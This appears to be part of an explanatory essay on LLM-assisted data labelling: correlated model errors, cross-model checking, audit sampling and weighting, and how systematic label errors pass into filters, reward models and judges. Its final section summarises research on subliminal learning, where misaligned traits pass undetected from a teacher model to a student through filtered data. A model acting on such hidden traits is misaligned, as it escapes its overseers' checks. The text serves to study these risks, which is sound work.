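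Human raters may also follow conventions that the written criteria leave out. On a set of essays by English learners, raters gave 36.3% of their scores at levels 4 and 5, while Jev and the three language models each gave at most 4.2%. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest an unstated convention as one explanation, but they didn't test it by rewriting the criteria.

Rounding can create a shared error. Nearly half of the essay labels were averages exactly halfway between two levels. On average, the Decider's scores were 0.46 levels too low when the researchers rounded these labels up and almost exactly right when they rounded them down.

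If the labelling guideline doesn't state a convention, every model that reads it is likely to make the same mistake, so a second model probably won't catch the first model's error.

Ambiguous items also explain some of the shared errors, but probably not most of them. Kohli found that on 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.67 independent votes. We would expect a shared blind spot to produce items that are easy for people but hard for every model.

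### Agreement on names and addresses

Agreement between models is better evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Yi used it to turn French medical directories from 1887 to 1906 into a table of doctors' names, addresses and consultation hours. The procedure has four steps:

1. Two models from different developers read each page independently.
2. If they give the same text for a field, it stands. If they differ, a person looks at the page and decides.
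3. A different pair of models does the same, with another person settling the disagreements.
4. A final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

Yi tested this on one page with 380 fields, which two people had already transcribed without help from a model. The first pair of models was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL, and the second was Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4. The first person reviewed 70 fields, the second reviewed 100, and the final reviewer corrected 16. The word error rate, roughly the share of words that are wrong, was between 4.4% and 14.1% for the individual models and 0.3% at the end.

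Two errors remained. One involved a faint accent on the name Douvillé, which looked like a speck on the page. The other involved the name Taibout, split by a hyphen at the end of a line, which three of the four models read as "Taitbout". The fourth, Grok, read it as "Taihout", so the second person had to decide, and he also chose "Taitbout". Paris has a well-known rue Taitbout, so perhaps the readers recognised a familiar name.

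The Taibout case also shows why checking for agreement between models works better here than on harassment labels. Grok was also wrong, but its error differed from the others', so the field went to a person. If the only options had been "harassment" and "not harassment", all four models would have given the same wrong label.

Each pair of models agreed on more than 85% of the full benchmark's 13,595 fields. A random check of 60 fields where models agreed found no errors, which is encouraging, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of nearly 5%. Yi also kept only 60 of the original 210 columns of text, partly by removing those where the models often disagreed, so the benchmark is probably easier than the directories as a whole.

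### When another model does help

Other results are more favourable to a second model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 open models check each other's answers on nine benchmarks. They measured the gain from checking as

share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 problems right, and a second model checking its answers accepts 63 of the right ones and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. Then 84% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 14 percentage points. If the second model accepted 24 of the wrong answers instead, the gain would be only about 2 points.

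The gain from checking was generally largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. The more similar two models' written solutions were, the more often the checker accepted wrong ones. Recent reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, but in only 1 to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

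The type of task may explain why different families helped more here than in Kohli's test. The gains were largest for mathematics and logic puzzles, where a checker can go through the steps. They were smaller for knowledge questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Recognising sarcasm is more like answering a knowledge question, since there is no calculation to follow.

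Other work supports combining different models, again mostly on problems with checkable answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the majority answer of several independently trained models to choose among candidate answers. It argues that this can work better than a model trained to score each step of the reasoning, provided that the models' errors don't coincide too much. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) found that combining models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families made errors more varied, but warns that models with similar training can agree on the same falsehood.

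*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with five errors then planted in each. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the improvement could come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

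This evidence is tentative. Song is the only author, and he excluded one set of Claude's reviews because he couldn't confirm that it was unedited model output. Claude also hadn't made the planted errors, so the test doesn't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a better way to measure that, using questions about medical images. It takes only wrong answers and compares how often a checker accepts its own with how often it accepts other models' wrong answers. The test also adjusts for how lenient each checker is in general and how readily checkers accept each model's errors. Before choosing a reviewer, a labelling project could make the same comparison using the labels that models got wrong on its gold set.

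### Giving the reviewer more than the comment

A check can also be more independent if the reviewer has information the labeller lacked. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how this can help even when the same model does both jobs. The reviewing model can compare conflicting answers from several runs, focus on one doubtful claim, look up a source, repeat a calculation, or follow a checklist based on past failures.

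Tools help because their results don't depend on the model's opinion. If code crashes when the reviewer runs it, the reviewer has evidence that it is faulty, however convincing it looked. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that such tools often improved models' judgements of long factual answers and, most of all, advanced programming. Results for advanced mathematics were mixed, and the tools made the process more complex and expensive. Tests can also be wrong, as OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

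TikTok expected a second model annotator to repeat the first one's labels, but its slower agent, which has tools, did improve them.

No program can test whether a comment is sarcastic, but a reviewer can read the rest of the discussion. For example, the edit history might show that the writer has just undone three careless changes by the person he is thanking. Given that history, even the model that made the original error might recognise the remark about the six-year-old as an insult. Adding such context may well be more useful than showing the comment alone to a different model, although none of these studies tested this on harassment labels.

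## How can confident errors be found if no human sees them?

Suppose a model labels 10,000 comments. The project accepts the 7,000 labels with scores above the cut-off, and experts read the other 3,000 comments. If 97% of the accepted labels are right, 210 wrong ones enter the dataset, perhaps including "not harassment" for the comment about the six-year-old. Assigning two experts to each of the 3,000 comments, or giving them twice as long, would not uncover any of the 210 errors.

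Raising the cut-off sends more items to people, but the errors with the highest scores come last.

So someone has to look at comments the model was sure about. At random, that means reading about 33 comments for each error.

### Why confident errors cluster

Researchers were looking for confident errors long before language models labelled data. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) call them "unknown unknowns" in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*.

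The paper's example is a model trained to tell cats from dogs using photos of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly there, so the model may learn to use colour alone. It would then confidently label a white dog as a cat, and repeat the error on other white dogs.

A language model may make a similar mistake with our comment. If polite wording in its training data nearly always appears in harmless comments, the model may misread most polite sarcasm. Other models may well do the same, since models often share errors.

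Lakkaraju and colleagues use this clustering to decide which confident labels an expert should check:

1. Collect the items that the model labelled with confidence above a threshold, which was 65% in their tests.
2. Sort them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description, such as the words its texts contain.
3. Have an expert check one item from each group.
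4. For each further check, pick the group with the highest total of two numbers: a score for the errors found there so far, and a bonus that is larger for groups with few checks.

The bonus stops the search from abandoning a group just because the first item checked was labelled correctly. In a test with cat and dog photos, the search repeatedly checked white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and rarely checked white cats. It did better than checking photos at random or checking the least confident labels first.

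However, the researchers had created most of these blind spots by removing groups of items from the training data in three of their four datasets. The tests show that the method can find clusters, but they don't measure how strongly a language model's errors cluster. The tests also allowed checks on 20% of the confident items, which would be 1,400 of our 7,000 comments.

The method also needs features that describe the cluster. Grouping comments by words such as "thanks" could put many politely sarcastic ones in the same cluster, but it would do little to group comments that only someone who knows the edit history would find insulting.

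### Paying people to fool the model

People can also look for a model's blind spots without grouping. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a classifier that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Less than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. If a classifier is right about 95% of both hateful and harmless pages, people would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it missed. They would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had flagged.

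Attenberg and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to submit pages that the classifier would misclassify. Workers earned one cent for every five pages, plus up to 50 cents for each error, with more for errors made at higher confidence. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find. The researchers then created separate tasks for finding harmless pages that were flagged and harmful pages that were missed.

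The hate-speech classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of pages in the usual check, a random sample spread evenly across the range of confidence scores. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless.

These errors also followed a pattern. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on the submitted pages alone, and it could distinguish the missed offensive pages from the wrongly flagged harmless ones fairly well, which would have been unlikely if the errors were unrelated. But some of the pattern may come from workers who found one trick and repeated it.

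The 27% measures how good people were at finding errors, so a project can't use it to estimate how many errors its dataset contains. Still, a project could pay people to write comments that its model mislabels, then search the dataset for similar comments.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers a better starting point by turning the model's confident decisions into readable rules and asking workers to find exceptions to them. For our dataset, one rule might be that comments with thanks and no swear words are harmless. Workers could quickly think of an exception, such as sarcastic thanks.

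### What TikTok's models don't see or hear

TikTok's labelling system shows what such clusters can look like. Its models receive 16 evenly spaced frames from each video, along with the title, on-screen text and a transcript of any speech. In a one-minute video, that is one frame about every four seconds, so a quick movement can start and finish between frames.

Chen and colleagues report that the system misses some fast sexual movements because it sees only frames and text from each video. It also misses violations that depend on sound, such as moaning, and can't detect silence, which counts as a sign of poor quality. The models may be fully confident in these cases, because the frames and text can look like those of an ordinary video. A second model that gets the same frames would have the same problem.

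Chen and colleagues call these failures relatively rare and plan to add smarter frame selection and tools that analyse sound. They don't report how many labels accepted without review are wrong for these reasons.

Chen and colleagues also compared errors across languages for the slower agent that relabels uncertain videos. In the language group where it did worst, the agent labelled 13.2% of harmless videos as sexually suggestive, against a comparison figure of 8.6%. They don't explain what the 8.6% covers, but it matches the rate for the whole test set, calculated from the published precision and recall. The worst group would therefore have about 460 more false alarms per 10,000 harmless videos than the average. They mention regional dress and slang as things such systems can misread.

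The gap could be partly due to chance, because the test set had only 778 harmless videos across all languages. If 150 of them were in the worst group, chance could move that group's rate by about five percentage points either way. Chen and colleagues want a broader audit of different groups before they let the system accept more labels without review, which seems right.

### What a random audit can show

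A random audit doesn't require anyone to guess where the errors are. If a share p of the accepted labels is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if experts check 300 accepted labels and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the 7,000 accepted labels, or about 70, are wrong.

In our example, 3% of the accepted labels are wrong, so an audit of 300 should find about 9 errors. It will almost certainly find some, but it may not reveal a particular cluster. Suppose 70 of the accepted comments (1%) are politely sarcastic and all have wrong labels. The audit would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Experts might need to see three examples before they noticed a pattern, and the chance that the audit includes at least three is only about 58%.

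If only 7 of the accepted comments (0.1%) are politely sarcastic, an audit of 300 comments would miss all 7 about 74% of the time, and an audit of 1,000 would miss all 7 about a third of the time.

Meta has a similar problem when it estimates how often people see content that breaks its rules. For very rare violations, it can give only an upper limit, because a precise figure would require a very large sample.

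An audit by subgroup can find more errors with the same number of checks. Suppose 350 of the accepted comments contain the word "thanks", and all 70 politely sarcastic comments are among them. A random audit of 300 accepted comments would include only about 15 of these. If experts instead check 50 of the 350, they should find about 10 errors, which would be hard to overlook.

The limit of 3/n applies to each subgroup separately, so showing that the error rate is below 1% in each of ten subgroups would take at least 3,000 checks, as many as the project already pays for on doubtful comments. Most projects can therefore afford this for only a few subgroups. Workers who try to fool the model can help choose which ones.

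### From 9 errors to 210

An audit can also estimate how many errors remain. If experts check 300 of 7,000 comments at random, each error they find represents about 23.3 errors (7,000 ÷ 300), so nine errors imply about 210 among the 7,000 comments. This estimate is rough because it rests on only nine errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 100 to 390.

Comments don't need equal chances of being checked, as long as the project knows each comment's chance. Suppose experts check 50 of the 350 comments with thanks and find 10 errors, and they check 250 of the other 6,650 and find 5. Inverse-probability weighting counts each error in the first group 7 times and each error in the second 26.6 times, which gives an estimate of 70 + 133 = 203 errors. Dividing 15 errors by 300 checks would give an error rate of 5%, or 350 errors in all 7,000 comments, which is too high because the audit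 checked a larger share of the group where errors were common.

Pinterest uses this weighting every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. As Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain, a post's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + ε)

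The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing moderation models, and ε is a small positive constant, so even a post those models confidently rate as harmless can enter the sample. The same daily sample also gives separate estimates for different countries or for older and newer posts.

A language model then labels the sampled posts. Pinterest reports that this is over ten times cheaper than human labelling. The weighting corrects for how Pinterest chose the posts, but not for mistakes in their labels, so the company also compares the model's labels with human judgements on part of the sample.

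As with flagged labels, false alarms matter most when real cases are rare. If one view in 1,000 goes to violating content and the model wrongly flags one harmless post in 1,000, about half of the posts it flags are harmless.

Our audit has the same weakness, because experts sometimes reject a right label. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

true error rate = (observed error rate − f) / (r − f)

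Here f is the share of correct labels that the experts reject, and r is the share of wrong labels that they catch. If f is 1% and r is 90%, the correction lowers an observed error rate of 3% to (3% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 2.2%, which is about 157 errors instead of 210.

### Confidence-driven inference

Labels the model is unsure about are wrong more often, so it makes sense for people to check more of them. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with inverse-probability weighting. The resulting method, confidence-driven inference, estimates figures for a whole dataset, such as the share of comments that are harassment.

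The language model labels every text, then estimates in response to a second prompt how likely the label is to be right. As people label some of the texts, a small prediction model learns how large the language model's errors tend to be at each level of confidence. Texts with larger expected errors are then more likely to be selected for human labelling, but every text has some chance.

For a share or an average, the estimate is

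θ̂ = (1/n) × Σ [λĤᵢ + (Hᵢ − λĤᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ]

where, for each of the n texts:

- Ĥᵢ is the model's label (1 for harassment, 0 for anything else).
- Hᵢ is the human label.
- ξᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not.
- πᵢ is the text's chance of selection.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the model. When λ is 1, the formula starts from the model's labels and adds a weighted correction for each error people find. A text with a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts 20 times if selected and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once.

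Suppose the model labels 1,200 of our 10,000 comments as harassment. Experts read all 3,000 doubtful comments, so π is 1 for these. They find 250 missed cases of harassment and 150 false alarms, which adds 100 to the total. Among the 300 audited comments, they find 8 missed cases and 1 false alarm, a net gain of 7, which adds 7 × 23.3 = 163. The estimate is 1,200 + 100 + 163 = 1,463, or 14.6% of the dataset. Without the audit, the estimate would have been 13.0%.

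If the project never checks accepted labels, their chance of selection is zero and no weight can correct for them.

Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on online requests, headlines about global warming and political news articles. In the table, a gain of 30% means that 500 human labels gave as precise an estimate as 650 would have without the model. A 90% confidence interval should contain the right value about 90% of the time, and the last column shows how often intervals based only on GPT-4o's labels did.

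| Estimated figure | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, equal chances and λ = 1 | GPT-4o alone: interval right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of words like "we" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between words like "proven" and a headline's stance | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

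On the headlines, GPT-4o alone got the direction wrong. Its labels implied that headlines with words such as "expert" or "proven" were more likely to treat global warming as a serious concern, but the human labels showed they were less likely to. Yet GPT-4o agreed with people more often on the headlines than on the other two datasets. A conclusion can still be wrong when overall agreement is high if the errors are more common in texts with certain words.

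Gligorić and colleagues report that their method needs over 25% fewer human labels, because it matched the precision of 1,000 human labels with between about 250 and 750. In the table, the two smallest gains are savings of about 23%, since 500 labels match the precision of 650.

The confidence scores may contribute less to this gain than the method's name suggests. In a separate test on the headlines, Gligorić and colleagues added so much noise to the scores that they barely distinguished right labels from wrong ones. The gain fell only from 43% to 41%, while the version with equal chances and λ = 1 lost 3%. They attribute this to λ, which the method sets to make the estimate as precise as possible. On this task, adjusting how far to rely on the model seems to have mattered more than choosing which texts to check.

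### When one error counts as a thousand

Selecting items for review by the model's confidence can give unreliable estimates of the number of confident errors. Suppose each of the 210 in our example has a 0.1% chance of selection because the model was very confident. About 81% of the time, nobody checks any of them, and the estimate is zero. The rest of the time, each error found counts as 1,000. The estimates average 210 over many repetitions, but each one is far off.

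The variance of the estimate includes this term for each item when λ is 1:

(H − Ĥ)² × (1/π − 1)

The term is zero when the model's label is right. When the label is wrong and π is 0.1%, it is 999.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) therefore mix two ways of choosing items:

chance of selection = (1 − ρ) × chance based on uncertainty + ρ × equal chance

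If humans can label 1,000 of 10,000 comments, equal chances would give each comment a 10% chance of being labelled. With ρ at 0.3, every comment keeps at least 30% of that, a 3% chance, so no error counts more than about 33 times. The method chooses ρ from the data and makes the chances more equal when the uncertainty scores may be poor.

They tested this on a survey of American voters, using a model trained on so little data that its uncertainty scores were poor. Selecting people by uncertainty alone gave less precise results than selecting them at random, and mixing the two methods gave more precise results than either. The proof that the mixture is never worse than either method applies to large samples, and a labelling project with a few hundred checks may be too small for it to hold.

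Correction can also add more error than it removes. When Wang and Li used 450 human labels to correct their estimates for the protest reports, every corrected estimate was further from the truth than those from uncorrected model labels. The models' errors did little harm there, and the small human sample added noise. But on news sentences, Qwen3-32B's uncorrected estimates were typically off by 12 to 17 percentage points, depending on whether Wang and Li used its bare labels or its percentages. The better of their two corrections reduced this to about 10 to 12 points.

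A project needs human labels to tell which case it is in. Adding more of them also makes a corrected estimate more precise, but doesn't reduce the error in an uncorrected one.

### The labels that stay wrong

This weighting corrects totals, not individual labels. After an audit of 300 comments finds 9 errors, experts can fix those 9, but the other 201 remain and the project doesn't know where they are. That may be fine for a researcher who only wants to know how common harassment is, but anyone who looks up the comment about the six-year-old will still find it labelled "not harassment".

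To fix more labels, the project has to use the errors it finds as clues. If experts find 10 sarcastic comments among 50 containing "thanks", they can read the other 300 comments containing "thanks" for $150, at $0.50 each, and correct the remaining 60 errors. The other 135 or so errors may share no feature that anyone could search for. Finding them all would mean reading the remaining 6,400 accepted comments, for $3,200.

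## What happens when the checked data trains or grades other models?

Correcting the total number of harassing comments doesn't help a website that trains a moderation filter on the 10,000 comments, because the filter learns from the individual labels. If the labelling model marked all 100 politely sarcastic comments as harmless, the filter will probably learn to let polite sarcasm through in new comments too.

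### Why 100 wrong labels can do more harm than 1,000

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which don't bias the labels in any particular direction, from systematic ones, which are consistent and predictable. A crowd worker's misclick is a random error, while a model that always misreads polite sarcasm makes a systematic one.

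Training favours whichever rule disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose two possible filters are right about all the other comments, but filter A treats polite sarcasm as harassment and filter B treats it as harmless. A is the better filter, and this is how often each would disagree with three versions of the labels:

| Labels for the 10,000 comments | Wrong labels | Disagreements with A | Disagreements with B |
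|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% flipped at random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Polite sarcasm always labelled harmless | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With 1,000 random errors, training still favours A. With 100 systematic ones, it favours B.

If a share η of the labels is flipped at random and a filter's true error rate is e, the filter disagrees with this share of the labels:

η + (1 − 2η) × e

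This rises with e as long as η is below 50%, so the better filter still comes out ahead on average. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives this preserved order as the reason that learning from randomly wrong labels works at all. Random errors do shrink A's lead, here from 100 labels to 80, so more examples are needed to detect it. Adding examples solves that problem, but 100,000 comments labelled by the model with the blind spot would only increase B's lead to 1,000.

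*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) derives a condition under which a model trained on noisy labels, and a smaller model trained on its answers, both recover the right label. For each true label, the right answer must be more common in the data than any wrong one by a certain margin. In a dataset with 2,000 harassing comments, the condition may well hold for harassment as a whole even if all 100 sarcastic ones are mislabelled, because the other 95% are labelled correctly.

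Some consistent errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained models on ratings all shifted in the same direction. The models performed about as well as before, while random errors steadily made them worse. A uniform shift keeps the best answer ranked first, so a model can learn to compensate for it, but an error that affects only some of the data, such as labelling one kind of harassment harmless, changes the ranking.

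### A test with the same mistake

Suppose the website holds back 1,000 comments to test two filters, A and B, and the same model has labelled and checked those too. Ten of the comments are harmful but politely sarcastic, and the model has marked them harmless. Filter A correctly flags those ten and scores 99%, while filter B misses them and scores 100%, so the website picks the worse filter.

If experts had settled the test labels instead, A would score 100% and B 99%. This would rank them correctly, but B's 99% would still look like a success unless someone scored polite sarcasm separately.

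### Comparisons that train a chatbot

Chatbots learn partly from preference data, in which each item has a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. Developers often use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual formula for the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of winning. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores.

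Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help replying to an editor who keeps undoing a change by accident. One answer explains the problem plainly, and a second thanks the editor and mentions a six-year-old who also enjoys pressing buttons. If the labelling model labels the second answer friendly and ranks it higher, the reward model may learn to reward polite sarcasm. This could be worse than a faulty filter. The filter only misjudges comments that people send, but the chatbot may start writing more sarcastic ones.

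In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) list known biases in models that judge answers, such as favouring longer answers, the answer shown first, or answers from models similar to themselves. They warn that adding a few human labels to many model labels doesn't generally correct these biases.

Suppose a model prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 comparisons, while people prefer it in 55% of 500 similar ones. In the combined data, the longer answer wins 69.3% of the time, so the human labels have almost no effect. Xia and colleagues instead have the model label the 500 human comparisons as well. They use the 15-point gap between the two sets of labels to estimate the model's bias, and subtract the effect of this gap from the training objective. They report results close to those from fully human-labelled data on three tasks.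 As with a random gold set, though, 500 comparisons would include too few cases of polite sarcasm to reliably correct the model's errors on them.

### Sending doubtful comparisons to people

Another approach is to choose which comparisons people label. *Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues, describes a method that learns which comparisons to give to humans and leaves the rest to a model.

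Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to make a similar choice:

1. A general-purpose language model labels every comparison.
2. They train a reward model on those labels.
3. They rank the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
4. They keep the labels near the top, have people relabel doubtful ones near the bottom, and simply reverse those at the very bottom.
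5. They train a new reward model on the improved labels and repeat the process.

Xu and colleagues tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers and of summaries. They report labels as accurate as fully human ones with 6 to 7% of the human work. Chatbots trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on the human labels, which suggests that the selection also removed some bad examples.

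Step 3 is the weak point because the reward model learns from the labels it is supposed to check. An occasional error conflicts with the pattern in the other labels, so it ranks at the bottom. But if the language model always prefers polite sarcasm, that preference is part of the pattern, and the wrong labels may rank at the top.

Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the top of the ranking before asking them for corrections, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most nine of 10,000 comparisons. The check is meant to catch a model that has badly misunderstood the task. A sample this small would usually miss a rare blind spot, and the overall accuracy figure could hide one too.

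### Skywork's 26 million comparisons

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the same idea on a much larger scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Their company, Skywork AI, collected 40 million public comparisons, most of which contained text written by language models, and kept 26 million.

In the first stage, people verified a gold set, and language models, given similar gold examples in the prompt, labelled more comparisons. The team trained a reward model on the models' labels, tested it on the gold set, and looked for more comparisons like the ones it got wrong. They did this eight times and collected about a million comparisons.

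The second stage had no human labelling. The team trained another reward model, the gold model, on the human-verified data alone. They kept a comparison if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage.

The best 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million comparisons averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. Adding discarded comparisons, with their labels reversed, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 88.6.

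The team also tested how much the human labels contributed. These are average scores after eight rounds of the first stage:

| How the team selected the data | Selected data only | With reversed labels added |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 72.2 | – |
| Models only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Models guided by human labels | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Model checking improves training, but most of the gain depends on human labels. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. The total, roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, is less than half a percent of the final dataset.

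These human labels weren't independent of models, though. Annotators could consult GPT-4o, Claude and other models, and models had already judged many of the factual answers before a person read them. In one test, labels made with the full set of tools raised the reward model's score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for labels made without any help. But annotators could also anchor on the models' judgments. If they accepted a mistake that several models share, it would enter the gold set, then the gold reward model, and then affect the selection of millions of comparisons.

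The benchmarks might not reveal such a mistake because most of their labels come from models or automatic methods, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. One exception is a benchmark with 16,000 human choices between chatbot answers. The 8-billion-parameter model matched 77.3% of those choices, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o, so the improvement isn't just agreement between models.

People also checked a sample from the second stage. They agreed with 86% of the labels that the team kept and 92% of those it reversed. Selection by two older reward models did much worse, at 71% and 60%. But if 14% of all 26 million comparisons are mislabelled, that is about 3.6 million errors. Their effect depends on whether they are scattered or concentrated in a few kinds of answer, which the 86% figure doesn't show.

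### Judges that favour their own students

Developers often have one language model write training examples for another, then use a language model to judge the trained model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of using the same model, or related models, for both jobs.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, which gave each teacher its own student. They then compared the students two at a time, with their teachers as judges.

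Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o judges, and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate when its own teacher judges is 20% higher than that average. The preference leakage score is the mean of this relative increase for the two students. If the students are equally good overall, a score of 20% means that the choice of judge changes the win rate by 20 percentage points.

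| Teachers, also used as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large for two pairs and almost absent for the third, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The score compares the judges only with each other, so if both favour the same features, it is zero however far they are from human opinion. The low score therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are fair judges.

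The bias was smaller when the judge and teacher were less closely related. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with judges from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% with older models from the same developers.

The score fell to 5.2% when the teachers only chose the better of two answers, instead of writing answers for the student to copy. This is good news for labelling projects, because a choice between two answers passes on much less of a model's style than a full answer does.

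Style explains much of the bias. In a later test with Gemini 2.0 as one of the judges, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it has a conflict of interest would help little. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three students wrote an answer was correct 82.4% of the time.

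Some developers now use one set of models to generate answers and another to label them. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes a benchmark built this way, with people auditing a sample. This removes the most direct form of leakage, but models from different developers can still share errors.

### Traits that pass through a filter

A reader who knows what to look for can see all the errors described so far, but not subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in Nature in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe the experiment and repeat part of it in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

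Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and a filter removed anything that referred to the trait. They trained a student model, which started as a copy of the same base model, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more often than a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. They also tested computer code and written reasoning as training data, and misaligned behaviour as a trait.

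Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the basic effect but found that it varies a lot. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred him, compared with 0.06% for the control student. For some animals, the effect was reversed, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect.

A simple classifier trained to distinguish one teacher model's numbers from ordinary ones had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. A better detector might exist, but a model that reads the lists one by one has no reason to flag any of them, since each is a valid answer to the prompt.

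Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original model unchanged. In their tests, the effect was strongest with a medium number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions that precede a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, and in 12.9% when given no instructions.

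This is a serious limit, but LoRA is common, and a project that trains a small model on its own labels may well use it.

Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student need the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that skill at counting letters passed from a teacher to a student through answers to ordinary requests. The student gained up to 32.5 percentage points, while one with a different base model gained nothing. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student picked up a preference for cats from numbers generated by a Qwen teacher, but it named cats in only a few percent of its answers, compared with 57 to 80% for a Qwen student. That result comes from one run per setting. The paper also cites work in which traits passed between model families through ordinary text, which is closer than numbers to what most developers train on.

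*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student can reproduce those numbers more closely by making the same shift, which also gives it the love of owls. Much of the shift is specific to one model, so a student with a different base model gains less from copying it.

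None of these experiments used yes-or-no labels. A correct "harassment" label is the same whichever model gave it, so labels can carry a hidden trait only through their pattern across many comments. A model's written reasons can carry a trait in many more ways. A project that trains on such reasons can lower the risk by choosing a student model from a different family than the model that wrote them, but it also needs to test how the student behaves, because the trait may not be visible in the training data.
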